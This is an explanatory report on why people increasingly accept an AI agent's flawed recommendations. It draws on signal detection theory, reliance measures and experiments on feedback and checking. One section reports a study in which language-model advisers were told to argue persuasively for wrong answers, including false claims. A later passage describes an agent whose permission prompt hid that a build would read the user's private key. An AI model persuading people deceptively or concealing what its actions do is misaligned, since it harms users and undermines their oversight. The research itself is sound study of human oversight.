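# How people come to accept repeated flawed recommendations from AI agents

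## What drift in acceptance is and how it is measured

Drift in acceptance is a rise over time in the share of an AI agent's flawed recommendations that people accept. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and proposes or takes actions. For example, an agent might read sales figures, forecast demand and draft a purchase order. The reviewer is the person who accepts, changes or rejects the proposal, and is often also the agent's user. A flawed recommendation is one that a competent reviewer with enough time and information would reject. Under some conditions, reviewers who see the same flaw week after week get worse at catching it.

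Suppose a company uses an agent to recommend inventory purchases. The agent makes 100 recommendations a week, 10 of which are flawed because they order too much slow-moving stock. In week 1, the purchasing staff accept 85 of the 90 sound recommendations and 4 of the 10 flawed ones. In week 20, they accept 88 sound recommendations and 9 flawed ones. A manager who tracks only total acceptance sees it rise from 89% to 97%, which looks like growing confidence in a good tool. But the catch rate, the share of flawed recommendations that reviewers reject or correct, falls from 60% to 10%.

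Overall accuracy is hardly a better guide. The staff decide correctly on 91 orders in week 1 (85 sound ones accepted, 6 flawed ones rejected) and on 89 in week 20. This two-point drop is easy to miss, even though by week 20 the staff would do slightly better by approving all 100 orders unread, which would get 90 right. Yet accuracy is the measure researchers use most. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 empirical papers on how people use AI advice, of which 16 measured decision accuracy. Eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often they switched to its answer. None of these measures shows whether people accepted the right advice and rejected the wrong advice.

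Automation researchers already had terms for parts of this problem. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output over other evidence, as when a buyer reads a warehouse report that lists eight months of stock and approves the recommended reorder anyway. Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that seems reliable, as when the buyer no longer opens the warehouse report. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Bias and complacency can both be present on the first day, whereas drift is a trend over time that they may help explain. Another possible explanation is the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a departure from its own standards as normal because no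 disaster has followed.

Calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, defined it as the match between people's trust in a system and its capabilities, and called trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust. They also distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour that workload and lack of time also affect. A survey of trust therefore cannot measure drift in acceptance, because a buyer can distrust the agent and still approve its orders when forty more are waiting.

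People can also be well calibrated on average and still review very poorly. In week 1 the staff accept 89% of the output of an agent that is right 90% of the time. A buyer who approved 90 of every 100 orders at random would match the agent's accuracy exactly, but would on average let through 9 of the 10 flawed orders. That buyer would have no resolution, Lee and See's separate term for how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability.

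Psychologists also use the word "drift" more broadly. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) use it for a gradual, often unnoticed shift away from a baseline. They separate cognitive drift, such as a change in what a person regards as adequate evidence, from behavioural drift, such as less verification of AI output. The paper presents a framework and reports no measurements, but it usefully requires anyone who alleges drift to name the baseline.

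### Cases that resemble drift

The same rise in total acceptance, or the same low catch rate, can come about in other ways. The table gives the purchasing example and three variations on it.

| What happened | Flawed items per 100, week 1 → week 20 | Total acceptance | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff drifted | 10 → 10 | 89% → 97% | 60% → 10% |
| The agent improved | 10 → 5 | 89% → 97% | 60% → 60% |
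| The agent's flaws became harder to see | 10 → 10 | 89% → 97% | 60% → 10% |
| Staff accepted nearly everything from the start | 10 → 10 | 97% → 97% | 10% → 10% |

If the agent improves, rising acceptance is justified trust. In the table, the improved agent makes only five flawed recommendations a week. The staff still catch three of them, and they accept all 95 sound ones. The manager's chart looks the same as it does under drift, so the manager can distinguish the two cases only by the catch rate.

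The catch rate can also mislead when the agent changes. Suppose that in week 1 the agent's over-orders were obvious, such as a year's supply of garden furniture in October, and that after a software update they are only a few weeks' supply too large. Staff who check exactly as they did before will catch fewer of them. Every figure in that row of the table matches the figure for drift, although the reviewers have not changed. To separate the two, reviewers must be tested at both dates on flaws that are equally hard to spot, for instance with seeded errors, which are known flaws placed among real items to see whether reviewers catch them.

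An agent can also get worse while its users keep relying on it in the same way. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed data from a chess study in which the quality of the AI's advice dropped partway through. The players' performance fell sharply and then partly recovered. Liu interprets this as people learning a way of using advice while it is good and continuing to use it that way after it gets worse. The harm in such a case comes from a habit that was sensible when it formed, and it can occur without any rise in the share of bad advice that people accept.

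When acceptance is high from the start, the problem is its level rather than a change over time. This may do more damage than drift because it begins on the first day, but it needs a different explanation because repetition didn't cause it. A one-session experiment that reports a single average can show that acceptance is high, but not whether it drifted. Most of the evidence has this limitation. Raees and Papangelis note that studies mostly measure reliance at fixed points and that its development over time is under-explored.

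### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer may miss a flawed order because it looks like a sound one, or because the reviewer has doubts and lets it pass. Signal detection theory puts a number on each. It supposes that every recommendation gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Flawed items give more of it on average, but the two distributions overlap, and the reviewer rejects an item when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, or c, is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models act, gives the usual formulas:

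d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using the theory to study people whose job is to find an AI system's errors. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, applied it to checking tasks in job tests where candidates work with an AI assistant. For a reviewer, rejecting a flawed item is a hit and rejecting a sound item is a false alarm. The purchasing staff's scores are as follows.

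| | Hit rate H | False-alarm rate F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 5/90 = 0.056 | 0.25 | −1.59 | 1.85 | 0.67 |
| Week 20 | 1/10 = 0.10 | 2/90 = 0.022 | −1.28 | −2.01 | 0.73 | 1.65 |

Sensitivity has fallen by more than half, so the staff are now much worse at telling flawed recommendations from sound ones. The criterion has also risen by about one standard deviation, which means they need far stronger evidence of a flaw before they reject a recommendation.

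The formulas can also be used in reverse to estimate what each change would do alone. With the sensitivity of week 1 and the criterion of week 20, the staff would catch about 24% of the flawed orders and reject almost no sound ones. With the criterion of week 1 and the sensitivity of week 20, they would catch about 38% of the flawed orders and wrongly reject 15% of the sound ones, and total acceptance would drop to about 83%. So if the staff had only become worse at telling flawed orders from sound ones, the manager's chart would show more rejections. The decline looks like confidence because the criterion also rose.

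When flaws become rarer or cost less to correct, reviewers have good reason to raise their criterion and require more evidence before objecting. The staff in the example have no such reason, because the agent still over-orders ten times a week and the flaws cost as much as before.

A lower d′ also does not prove that anyone has lost skill. If buyers examined one order in six as carefully as ever and approved the rest unopened, they would catch 10% of the flawed orders and reject just under 1% of the sound ones. The formulas would give them a sensitivity of about 1.07 and a criterion of 1.82, even though they were as good as before at spotting flaws in the orders they examined. The theory assumes that people examine every item in the same way, which may not be true when approval is routine. Records of how long each order stayed open on the screen would help distinguish skipped checks from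 poor ones.

Small samples are a more common problem. The difference between six catches out of ten and one out of ten is large, but Fisher's exact test on those two weeks alone gives a p-value of about 0.06. Pooling four weeks at each end, with 24 catches in 40 and 4 in 40, would leave little doubt about the difference. A week with no catches also makes z(H) infinite, which is commonly corrected by adding half a case to each count of rejections and one to each total. Here the correction changes the two sensitivities to 1.78 and 0.82 but does not change the conclusion.

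*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite convention, counting following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. Sensitivity is the same under both conventions, but the criterion changes sign. On this scale, the purchasing staff's criterion goes from −0.67 to −1.65, and a negative value means a readiness to accept.

### Reliance measured against a first judgement

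Sensitivity and criterion describe how reviewers respond to good and bad advice, but not what they would have decided without it. A buyer who approves an agent's over-order may have thought the quantity too high and deferred to the agent, or may have been about to order the same amount. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced two measures to distinguish these cases. In their procedure, a person decides alone, sees the AI's advice, then decides again.

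Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person switches to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often a person keeps their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1, and a perfect reviewer scores 1 on each.

Both measures need known right answers to classify the advice and the person's first judgement as right or wrong. They also need that judgement recorded before the advice appears, because a buyer who has seen the agent's figure can no longer reliably report what they would have chosen without it. Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the outset. If both say 200 units and the final order is for 200, nobody can tell from the record whether the buyer relied on the agent, on their own estimate or on both.

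For the purchasing staff, RSR can help show whether a low catch rate comes from deferring to the agent or from poor judgement of their own. Suppose each buyer writes down a quantity before seeing the agent's. In week 1, the buyers' own figures are sound for 8 of the 10 items that the agent gets wrong, and they keep 6 of those figures, an RSR of 75%. In week 20, they catch only 1 of 10. If their own figures are still sound for 8 items, RSR has dropped to 12.5%, and they are mostly abandoning sound figures for the agent's wrong ones. If their own figures are now sound for only 2, RSR is 50%, and most of the decline comes from their own judgement. Liu draws a related distinction by scoring people on the cases where the AI is wrong, both before and after they see its advice, so that weak competence is not mistaken for deference.

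The two ratios have to be read together, because a buyer who rejects everything the agent proposes has a perfect RSR and a RAIR of zero. Liu found a milder form of this in data on judgements about art, where the participants who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. Drift would appear as a falling RSR, often with a rising RAIR, as people accept more advice regardless of its quality. If RAIR rises while RSR stays steady, people's use of the advice has improved.

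A pooled score may not show which of these has happened. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Chance could easily explain that difference, so there was no evidence that explanations helped participants catch errors.

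When AI advice differed from their own answer, people in these experiments were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with wrong advice on half of the 16 reviews. Those who saw the advice without explanations had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. Berger and colleagues found a similar pattern after pooling ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements on matters from skin lesions to deepfakes. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own in 80% of cases where it disagreed and was wrong.

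The procedure may be part of the reason. Someone who has just committed to an answer has a reason to defend it, and has already done the thinking that a routine approval lets a person skip. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step design and 20 relied on novices, mostly crowd workers or other lay participants. A purchasing clerk approving a queue of finished orders normally records no first judgement. Laboratory RSR figures therefore probably overstate how well such a clerk resists bad advice. A company that measured drift by making its buyers write down a quantity first would probably also reduce the drift.

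## Why people keep following a bad adviser when they get no feedback

A buyer who approves an agent's recommendation to order too much stock gets another chance to notice the flaw when the stock doesn't sell. Researchers call this outcome feedback, which is information people get after a decision about whether the recommendation was right. Even buyers who are poor at spotting flaws in advance could learn which agents to distrust if they got this feedback on every order, but in most work people get very little of it.

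### How the evidence gets lost

To learn from a bad order, a buyer has to see that it turned out badly soon enough to connect the result with the agent's recommendation. The buyer then has to work out how much of the result was due to the agent, hold the agent responsible for that part, and check its later orders more closely. If any of these steps fails, the buyer keeps treating the agent as before.

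Some flaws go unnoticed. Surplus stock in a half-empty warehouse ties up money without getting in anyone's way, and a sales team may clear it in a promotion that nobody connects with the original order. Sometimes there is no result to see. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of a college, which never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Similarly, a buyer who rejects a sound order never learns whether the stock would have sold.

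Other results come too late. If slow-moving stock takes 20 weeks to become a visible problem, an agent that makes 100 recommendations a week will have made 2,000 more by then, about 200 of them flawed. When the stock piles up, a mild winter or a competitor's price cut may be as plausible a cause as the agent's forecast. The buyer may also blame the supplier, a colleague or a different agent.

Together these losses can make a poor agent look excellent. Suppose a user accepts 200 recommendations, of which 10%, or 20, are flawed. If people trace only 5% of those flaws back to the agent, the user learns of one failure. A user who counts the other 199 recommendations as successes will infer an error rate of 0.5%, one-twentieth of the true rate. In general, if p is the share of recommendations that are flawed and q is the share of flaws that people trace to the agent,

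apparent error rate = p × q

The user cannot correct for this without knowing q, because an agent that made only two flawed recommendations in 200, one of which came to light, would look the same. The number of failures a user sees also depends on luck. If each of the 20 flaws has an independent 5% chance of coming to light, 36% of users in this position will see no failures, and about 8% will see three or more.

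The user mistakenly assumes that a recommendation worked if they hear nothing about its result. Suppose people also trace the results of 5% of the 180 sound recommendations, so the user knows that nine recommendations turned out well and one badly. Someone who counted only those ten would correctly estimate the error rate at 10%. But with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 45%, so even this user could not rule out that the agent was nearly perfect.

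Users also learn about flaws by catching them before approval. If c is the catch rate, the formula becomes

apparent error rate = p × [c + (1 − c) × q]

The agent's apparent error rate is 6.2% when the purchasing staff catch 60% of its flaws, and about 1.5% when they catch 10%. It seems four times as reliable in the second case only because the staff miss more of its flaws. In principle, this could turn a lapse in checking into drift, since the staff would have an apparent reason to check even less. But this depends on people holding the flaws they catch against the agent, and there is experimental evidence that they may not.

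### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could recognise a bad AI adviser with and without feedback. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that people in a trial run got only 47% right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, in text chats of up to five minutes, and answered each one again after its chat.

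The AI adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers instructed it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser argued for the right answer every time, a "mixed" adviser did so in two of the four, and an "unhelpful" adviser never did. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The main measure was how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in that last conversation.

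| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Helpful (100% accurate) | Mixed (50%) | Unhelpful (0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | 420 in all of Experiment 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, AI adviser | 386 in all of Experiment 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
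| 4, human adviser | | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and they relied less on advisers with worse records. The difference between the helpful and unhelpful advisers was statistically significant, but the smaller differences between each of them and the mixed adviser were not. Even so, 61% of participants followed the unhelpful adviser on the last question, after seeing it fail four times in a row. They had been very unsure about that question, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. Participants rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many of them followed an adviser they did not trust.

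Experiment 2 repeated the procedure without feedback, and the adviser's record made no difference. An adviser that had been wrong four times persuaded 89% of participants, and one that had been right four times persuaded 90%.

This result had two weaknesses. The researchers ran the two experiments at different times, and persuasion was near 90% in every group, which left little room for a difference to appear. Experiment 3 addressed both by randomly assigning students to receive feedback or not, and by using the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence for the last conversation. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so the catch rate is the share of participants who resisted it. Against the unhelpful adviser, the catch rate was 79% with feedback and 52% without.

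Without feedback, participants accepted the wrong answer slightly more often from the unhelpful adviser than from the helpful one, but chance could easily explain the difference. If the 97 people in those two groups were split about evenly, the 95% confidence interval for the helpful adviser's advantage runs from roughly −30 to +10 percentage points. With feedback, the advantage was 46 points. The adviser's record may therefore have a small effect without feedback, but the results rule out one close to 46 points.

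When the adviser had a good record, feedback made participants more likely to accept bad advice. Of those who had seen the helpful adviser proved right four times, 67% then gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% of those who got no feedback. Users may therefore accept more of an accurate agent's occasional errors when they can see how accurate it has been.

Experiment 4 recruited adults online, gave all of them feedback and had some of them act as advisers. Over all five conversations, participants agreed with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. The gap existed in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a record. A good record helped the AI advisers far more than the human ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers arguing for an answer they did not understand may have explained it so badly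 that they got little credit for being right.

### High from the start, then flat

None of these experiments found that acceptance of bad advice drifted over time. In Experiment 2, persuasion showed no systematic change over the first four conversations in any group. It was higher in the fifth, but the researchers had chosen a question for that conversation that the participant was especially unsure about, so the result can't be compared with the earlier ones. The pattern resembles that of purchasing staff who approve nearly everything from week 1.

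The clearest rise in persuasion without feedback came in Experiment 3, where persuasion by the helpful adviser rose from 65% to 100% over the first four conversations. That adviser was right each time, so participants were accepting more good advice. The 100% figure comes from only 18 cases, and persuasion dropped to 38% in the final conversation. In Experiment 4, a run of correct advice did not significantly raise persuasion above its level in the first conversation. One exploratory comparison found a rise for AI advisers, from 74% to 90%, but those participants had feedback showing that the adviser was right.

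Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. On this evidence, missing feedback explains why acceptance of bad advice does not fall, but not why it rises among the purchasing staff from week 1 to week 20. Explaining that drift requires a further cause, such as people paying less attention as they approve more recommendations.

If users take silence for success, their trust should grow with every recommendation that causes no visible trouble, as in the calculation with 199 apparent successes. Participants without feedback showed no such growth over five conversations, but their trust was already high, and five uneventful conversations are much weaker evidence than 199. The experiments therefore don't show whether trust grows this way over months.

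Participants without feedback noticed some of the false claims. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. Yet they later trusted it as much as other participants trusted an adviser that had been right throughout. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Likewise, a buyer who corrects an agent's over-order may think no worse of the agent, in which case even catching most of its errors will not make the buyer more careful.

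The experiments differ from office work in ways that affect how far the results carry over:

- **The participants.** The first three experiments used undergraduates at one American university. The fourth used older adults but had no group without feedback, so the central result rests on students.
- **The time span.** Each person had five short conversations in one session. An employee may deal with an agent hundreds of times over several months and pick up occasional evidence about its accuracy along the way.
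- **The stakes.** Nobody earned more for being right, whereas a buyer may have to answer for a bad order.
- **The adviser's instructions.** The model was trying to persuade people of assigned answers, many of them false. An ordinary agent's errors are usually unintended, and it may argue for them less forcefully.

The instruction to persuade probably made people accept more of the advice. In Experiment 3, conversations changed 42% of final answers, while a one-line hint that named an answer changed 17%. But the instruction probably does not explain why people failed to tell good advisers from bad, because the hints contained no argument and participants without feedback still followed those from the helpful and unhelpful sources at similar rates, 19% and 16%.

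In another respect, the experiments made the task unusually easy, because an adviser that is always wrong should be the simplest kind to identify. An agent with a 10% error rate has a 66% chance of making no mistake in its first four recommendations, so people would need much longer to detect its errors, even with perfect feedback.

### Judging an adviser by its agreement

Earlier studies found that people can sometimes judge an adviser without being given the answers. As Jones and colleagues describe it, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to guess the year of historical events and gave them advice as an estimate with a range. A range from 1100 to 2020 suggests that the adviser doesn't know the date, and anyone who knows roughly when the United States constitution was signed can tell that an estimate of 1450 is far off. A wrong answer to a two-choice question reveals much less about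 the adviser, and a fluent adviser can give reasons for it.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people can learn how reliable an adviser is without feedback by noting how often the adviser agrees with them, and giving more weight to cases in which they were confident in their own judgement. This works when their confident judgements are mostly right.

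A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the user is right with probability a, the adviser is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

probability of agreement = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

A user who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser on 74% of questions and with a 60% accurate adviser on 56%. Over enough questions, the user will agree noticeably more often with the better adviser. But a user who is right only half the time will agree with both advisers on 50% of questions, and so can't learn from agreement which one is better.

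Jones and colleagues created that situation by selecting questions so that each participant's first answers were right in two of the first four conversations and wrong in the other two. Every adviser agreed with the participant twice, so participants could not use agreement to tell a helpful adviser from an unhelpful one. The earlier studies show that people can judge an adviser when they know something about the subject, but in the newer ones they do badly when their knowledge doesn't help them.

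Work with an agent can resemble either case. An experienced buyer who estimates a quantity before looking at the agent's figure has a useful check on it. But people often consult AI systems because they do not know the answer.

Agreement can also mislead, because a user and an agent may make the same errors. Lu and Yin had 301 online workers predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their partner again. The researchers chose the first 20 cases because people tend to feel sure about them. In these cases, one version of an AI model agreed with the majority view 40% of the time, another 70% and another 100%. All three were right 70% of the time, and participants received no feedback. People tend to be unsure about the next ten cases, and all three versions made identical predictions for them.

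Participants who had seen the most agreement were more likely to switch to the model's answer than those who had seen the least. They also thought the model was more accurate, although its accuracy was the same in every group. When the model was wrong, the groups that had seen more agreement gave its answer as their final answer more often.

In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 participants, after the first 20 cases, whether the model had been right 50% or 80% of the time. Participants then relied more on the more accurate model, and earlier agreement with the model no longer had a detectable effect on its own. Disagreement affected reliance less consistently. In a third experiment, disagreeing with the model on judgements they were confident about made people rely on it less only if they had also agreed with it mainly on judgements they were confident about.

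This suggests one way a repeated flaw could raise acceptance. If a buyer also overestimates demand for garden furniture, the agent's over-orders will look sensible, and each one may strengthen the buyer's confidence in the agent. Lu and Yin compared groups at one point and did not follow individuals over time, so their results make it plausible that drift happens this way but do not demonstrate it.

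### Late results and misplaced blame

Even when a bad result is obvious, people may correct the wrong thing. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval game. Players had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to send to defend, and another recommended how many to send to attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes. They could see a running score throughout and a final score at the end, but each decision changed the situation for later ones, so they could not easily trace a loss to a single move.

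The researchers analysed six games from each of 26 players. Scores depended mostly on the timing of the defence. Players did best when they sent defenders out late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser favoured sending them immediately and together. The timing of the attack mattered less, yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking later, including many who left their defence strategy unchanged. After a good game, they mostly kept the same attack timing.

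Parakh and Feigh think that players blamed their losses on having too few defenders and so held aircraft back from the attack. That would have been a reasonable guess, but holding aircraft back didn't fix the more damaging problem. Something similar could happen in a company where one agent forecasts demand and another places orders based on the forecast. If the forecasts are too high, managers who respond to surplus stock by capping order sizes will leave the flawed forecasts uncorrected.

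The evidence for misplaced blame is indirect. The researchers asked players when they thought each adviser was wrong but did not analyse the answers, so they inferred blame from changes in play. They also identified the best strategy from the scores in these games but did not prove it optimal. Because every player had two advisers and the same delay, the study cannot show that either caused the mistaken corrections. A comparison group with one adviser, or with an explanation after each move, would have helped test this.

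People may also misjudge why an adviser is wrong. After Experiment 1, Jones and colleagues asked participants whether the adviser had made honest errors or had been instructed to argue for wrong answers. Participants with the unhelpful adviser rated the two explanations almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, even though the adviser had been wrong on purpose every time. A user who attributes a systematic flaw to honest error has less reason to expect the flaw to recur.

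### Slow learning from clear feedback

People adjust their view of an adviser less than they should, even when feedback is immediate and unambiguous. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. On each of 30 trials, participants chose whether to use the assistant's answer, saw the correct one, and then estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

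The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In the version they used, a person's starting belief counts as a number of imaginary past observations, n. After outcome number t, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the belief should change by

(outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

If someone starts out 80% confident in an agent, and that confidence carries as much weight as ten observations, it should drop to 72.7% when the agent's first recommendation fails. Biswas and colleagues found that people adjusted their confidence in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, which in this example would leave it at about 76%.

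The formula also shows why a late failure has so little effect. Suppose this person counts 199 recommendations as successes before learning of one failure. Their confidence will have risen to 99.0% by then, and the failure should lower it only to 98.6%, while the agent's true accuracy is still 90%. Even perfect reasoning leads to overtrust if most failures are missing from the evidence. Slow updating offers some protection in this case because people's confidence rises more slowly when they hear nothing.

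Beliefs about the assistant's accuracy also carried over from one task to the next, even though the tasks were unrelated and its accuracy differed between them. People who rated the assistant ten points higher at the end of one task began the next rating it about three points higher. An agent that writes excellent emails could therefore gain some undeserved trust for its purchase orders. People who were more willing to trust automation in general also started with higher estimates, by about eight points for each additional point on a five-point scale. Participants who thought the assistant was more accurate were more likely to use its answers.

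The average rate of learning hides large differences between trials and between people. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of estimates did not change at all after feedback. When people did change an estimate, they moved it about as far as Bayes' rule required. They were more likely to change it when the outcome was further from what they expected, and less likely when their opinion of the assistant was already high.

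Some participants never changed an estimate within any of the three tasks. Their average error stayed at 29.5 percentage points from the start of a task to the end, while everyone else's fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. These participants may still have learned something, since people may round their answers, tire of moving a slider or ignore small changes of opinion. But they had seen outcomes just as surprising as the others had.

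Personal traits predicted little of this. Knowledge of AI, willingness to trust automation and enjoyment of effortful thinking did not reliably predict whose estimates stayed flat during a task. Among Jones and colleagues' participants, people one standard deviation higher on enjoyment of effortful thinking were only about four percentage points less likely to be persuaded. Those who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. However, only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so professionals reviewing work in their own field might do better.

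## How checking declines as approvals accumulate

Missing feedback alone does not explain the fall in the purchasing staff's catch rate, so they must also be checking fewer orders or checking them less well. At least four processes could cause this, and a manager who sees only the catch rate can't tell them apart.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. If every approval screen looks the same, a buyer may click before taking in its contents. Research on computer security found that people pay less attention to warnings they have seen many times.

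Rare targets are harder to catch than common ones. People who search X-ray images of luggage for weapons miss a larger share of them when weapons are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Signal detection theory can account for this through the criterion. If missing a flaw and rejecting a sound order are equally bad, and a share p of orders is flawed, the criterion that minimises errors is

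c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

For a buyer with the staff's week-1 sensitivity of 1.85, the best criterion catches about 40% of flawed orders if the buyer believes that 10% of orders are flawed, but only about 3% if the buyer believes that 0.5% are. In the second case, the buyer still examines every order as closely as in the first, but almost none look suspicious enough to reject.

A buyer's attention can also go to other work, such as a phone call with a supplier, or the buyer may decide that checking is no longer worth the time.

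Each of these causes of reduced checking should respond to a different change. A new screen design should regain a habituated buyer's attention, at least for a while, and a lighter workload should help a distracted buyer. Neither should have much effect on a buyer who has concluded that checking is a waste of time, but that buyer might check more if the stakes rose or if they learned that the agent was less accurate than it seemed.

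Software researchers often speak of approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, uses the term for what happens when frequent permission prompts lead many users to approve everything blindly or turn the prompts off. Any of the four processes could produce this behaviour, although the name suggests tiredness.

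### Monitoring a machine while doing other work

The classic evidence on divided attention comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), in which 40 people used a PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed either high or low throughout for some participants, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

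After about 20 minutes of monitoring automation alongside other tasks, people were substantially worse at noticing its failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both cases. Within sessions of this length, then, people became complacent only when they also had other tasks to do.

Some of the people with constant automation had a routine that was consistently poor, so steady performance may encourage complacency even when it is bad. A purchasing agent that over-orders at the same rate every week, for example, performs steadily but poorly.

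Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research that followed in 2010. They found complacency among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. But most of that research concerned people monitoring equipment. Noticing that a machine has missed a malfunction is a different task from judging whether an order for 400 units is too large, and a buyer may look carefully at a flawed order and still misjudge it.

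### When a check is worth its cost

A buyer who skips checks may be making a reasonable choice. A check pays when

p × q × L > c

Here p is the flaw rate the buyer believes in, q is the chance that a check catches a flaw, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is now the cost of the check. Suppose q is 0.6, L is 50 and c is 1. At a believed flaw rate of 10%, a check is worth 3, which is more than it costs, so the buyer should make it. At 0.5%, the apparent error rate for someone who counts 199 silent approvals as successes, a check is worth only 0.15, so the buyer stops checking. A check's value equals its cost at a believed rate of 3.3%.

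If the true flaw rate is still 10%, each skipped check saves 1 but loses 3 on average. Over a week of 100 orders, skipping every check saves the staff 100 in checking costs and loses the company 300.

Even a careful buyer can stop checking by chance. Suppose a buyer correctly believes at the start that 10% of orders are flawed, gives that belief the weight of ten observations, and updates it by Bayes' rule. After 21 orders without a visible flaw, the believed rate drops below 3.3% and the buyer stops checking. A buyer who checks every order catches a flaw in 6% of them, so about 27% of such buyers would catch none in the first 21 and stop on about the second day. After that they catch no flaws, so only a bad outcome that someone traces to the agent can change their minds.

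If the buyer revised the belief only half as far each time, as the average participant did in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, the buyer would need about 80 uneventful orders to reach the same point. The chance of catching nothing in that many checks is less than 1%.

The rule is also too narrow for a recurring flaw because it includes only the loss on the current order. If catching the flaw once lets the company correct the agent, the check also prevents later losses. At a believed flaw rate of 0.5%, a check is worthwhile once L exceeds 333, and ten bad orders a week at 50 each cost 500 a week. But the buyer may have little reason to consider those losses. If only a tenth of the loss on an order affects the buyer personally, L is 5, and a check is worth 0.3 to them even when they believe that 10% of orders are flawed.

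Some checks are worth little because the reviewer can't see the problem. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that asks to run an ordinary build command on a project containing malicious code. The prompt shows only the command, but the build also reads the user's private login key. If the reviewer's chance of catching a flaw is 5% instead of 60%, a check is worth only 0.25 at a flaw rate of 10%. A user who clicks through such prompts may have learned, correctly, that reading them rarely helps.

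#### The effort of correcting

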